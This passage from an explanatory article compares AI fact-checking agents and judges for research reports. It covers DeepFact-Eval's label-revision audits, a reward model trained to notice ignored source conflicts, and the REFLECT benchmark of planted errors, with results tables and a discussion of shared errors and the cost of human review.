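Huang and colleagues therefore made the labels open to revision. If a checking agent disagrees with a label, it has to submit its own verdict with evidence. An auditor, here the student, compares this with the reasons for the current label and keeps whichever is stronger. Only then do the researchers score the agent, against the updated labels. They ran three rounds of this with increasingly strong agents:

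| Round | Agent | Hidden sentences right | Claims that needed work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Some of the improvement could have come from looking at the same sentences again, since no group did so without an agent. However, a breakdown that matches the first audit suggests that the agents mattered. Students corrected four out of five of the sentences that only they had gotten wrong, but none of the 11.2 percent of hidden sentences that both student and agent had gotten wrong. The sentences that both got wrong may have been harder, though.

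DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checking agent, reads the whole report for context, plans several searches and summarizes the documents it finds. It then goes back to each document with specific questions about details that a summary may have dropped, and searches again if the evidence isn't sufficient. The following table compares it with other checkers, all running on GPT-4.1:

| Checker | Accuracy | Approved claims that are supported | Supported claims that it approves | Cost per claim |
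|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at once | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | 58.0% | 86.7% | $0.62 |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | negligible |

Roughly 60 percent of the test claims are supported, so a checker that approved every claim would be right roughly 60 percent of the time. FIRE and SAFE did slightly worse than that. They use short search snippets, which works for simple facts, but they often reject a claim when the snippets don't settle it. GPT-Researcher instead approves nearly every claim, including many that merely match the topic of the pages it finds.

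DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably real but smaller than the table suggests, because two versions of it had helped revise the labels. SmolAgents had one chance to help revise them, and the other checkers had none. These checkers lost a point wherever they were right and the current label was wrong. But Huang and colleagues report that no other checker beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden sentences, whose labels didn't depend on any agent.

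The researchers also tested the agent on older collections. It agreed with 84.6 percent of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7 percent after they reviewed the disagreements. This review could raise the score but not lower it, because it left out any cases where the agent had agreed with a wrong label.

At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232. Checking related claims in groups of ten would cut the cost to $42, but about a quarter of the claims approved this way would be unsupported. Grouped checking may therefore be more useful for deciding what to look at first than for approving a report.

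### Training a judge to notice ignored conflicts

A general-purpose model isn't the only option for a judge. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, trained small models for the job. A reward model is a judge whose scores serve as the training signal for another model. Theirs reads a question, the pages that a search agent retrieved and the agent's answer, and then goes through six questions:

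1. Does the main claim cite a relevant page?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
3. Does their evidence come from independent origins?
4. If the sources conflict, does the answer acknowledge this?
5. Does the answer stay within what the sources agree on or, if they conflict, attribute each position to its source?
6. If they conflict, does the answer weigh their authority and age properly?

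The label is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. Label 4 therefore marks answers that ignore a conflict among their sources.

An audit of 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant by the Chinese company Tencent, shows why such a category is useful. All had already passed a correctness check, but 85 cited several pages that traced back to a single origin, and another 32 ignored a conflict. Only about 22 acknowledged a conflict, and 5 of those handled it properly. The evaluation stops at an answer's first failure, so it may have missed conflicts in answers that failed an earlier check. Almost all the data is in Chinese and comes from one service, so the rates could differ elsewhere.

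Real answers contain too few examples of the later failures to train on, so the researchers built cases by rewriting answers and adding documents to real search results. Their benchmark has 1,160 such cases, 140 of which involve an ignored conflict. In an early version, the added documents had standard dates and unusually clean text, and a handwritten rule based on these features found 90 percent of them without false alarms. A judge could have learned to spot the added documents instead of the conflicts. After the researchers matched the added documents to the style of the surrounding pages, the rule found none of them.

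Training raised the share of cases that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, labeled correctly from 38.3 to 83.9 percent. The best untrained model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6 percent but wrote more than six times as much text per verdict. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help untrained models. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52.9 percent at medium effort to 41.6 percent at high effort. The researchers removed cases in which human experts disagreed with the verdicts of strong models, so the remaining cases may be clearer than real answers.

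Zhao and colleagues then used the trained judge to improve a writing model, Qwen3-8B, which wrote answers from fixed search results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 512 answers from before and after the training:

| First failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| Several pages, one origin | 123 | 172 |
| Conflict ignored | 63 | 110 |
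| Poor combination or attribution | 53 | 123 |
| Poor weighing of the sources | 20 | 33 |
| None | 25 | 50 |

The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and twice as many answers passed every question. But most of the improvement came from answers that now cited their sources properly, and more answers ignored a conflict than before.

A fairer comparison includes only answers that got as far as the question about conflicts. Of these, 63 of 161 (39 percent) ignored a conflict before the training, compared with 110 of 316 (35 percent) after it. The share that passed everything stayed at 16 percent. The answers that newly reached this question may have been harder cases, so the model could have improved more than these figures suggest. Still, there is little evidence here that it learned to handle conflicts, which a developer who looked only at the average label would miss.

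### How well judges find planted errors

The same small model did very badly before training, which raises the question of how reliable judges are without training for the task. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to plant one error in each of a set of records and reports from research agents. An error might be a fabricated finding, a citation of the wrong source or a search that omits part of the user's request. Two annotators confirmed that the error was there and that the rest was essentially unchanged. This produced 472 pairs of original and damaged versions, and a judge succeeded on a pair if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

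The best results were 45.7 percent for errors in reasoning, 54.5 percent for errors in using tools and 47.5 percent for errors in final reports. Contradictions within a report fall under incoherence, a category with only 29 pairs. The best judge found 19 of them.

These rates count a tie as a failure, so they don't mean that judges do worse than a coin toss. Ties are likely when a judge rates each version separately on a few five-point scales. Qwen3-32B scored 0.0 percent on reasoning, which random guessing would hardly ever produce, so it presumably gave most pairs the same score. The paper doesn't report how many failures were ties. Either way, a system that relies on such ratings to stop bad reports would let most of these errors through.

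Judges did better when they rated a single step or passage:

| Judge | Reasoning: whole record | Reasoning: one step | Report: whole text | Report: one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

This is a good reason to check claims one at a time, but the comparison overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the judge saw the step that contained the error. A judge in a working system has to check every step and will wrongly flag some sound ones, and *Time to REFLECT* doesn't measure those false alarms. Some errors, such as a slow drift off the subject, were also easier to see in the whole text, so checking single claims can't fully replace reading the report.

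Zhao and colleagues got much higher scores from their judges, but those judges answered specific questions about sources and citations, while the judges here gave general ratings for qualities such as coherence. Specific questions probably help a lot, though nobody has tried both methods on the same errors.

### Shared errors and human review

Adding a checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a report has 10 false claims and the checker misses 20 percent of false claims. If its mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, 2 false claims get through. Now suppose that 5 of the 10 come from a misconception that both models picked up in training. If the checker misses all 5 of those and 20 percent of the others, 6 get through. A checker that searches the same pool of pages as the writer has a similar weakness, as the defenses against false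 documents showed.

People seem to be useful partly because they make different mistakes from agents. In Huang and colleagues' first audit, the students were wrong about 39.2 percent of the hidden sentences and the agent about 27.3 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about 10.7 percent of the time, and the actual rate was 11.2 percent. Agents can also audit each other, and in the same study every pairing did better on the hidden sentences than the audited agent did alone. But these agents ran on two models from the same company, and the researchers didn't measure how much the agents' mistakes overlapped.

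Human review is slow. Experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing 944 claims for the DeepFact benchmark, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, reviewing a report with 100 claims would take about 42 hours, longer than many people would spend writing it.

When reviewing disagreements in the last round, the students spent about 30 percent as long on each claim as they had at the start, partly because they already knew the reports. They may not need to review every disagreement. When Huang and colleagues simulated a review of a random three quarters of the disagreements, the final accuracy was 89.5 percent, compared with 90.9 percent for a full review.

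But if people review only the claims that checkers disagree on, they will never see a claim that every checker got wrong. To estimate how many such claims there are, someone has to check a random sample of the approved claims from scratch, which takes the full 25 minutes or more per claim.
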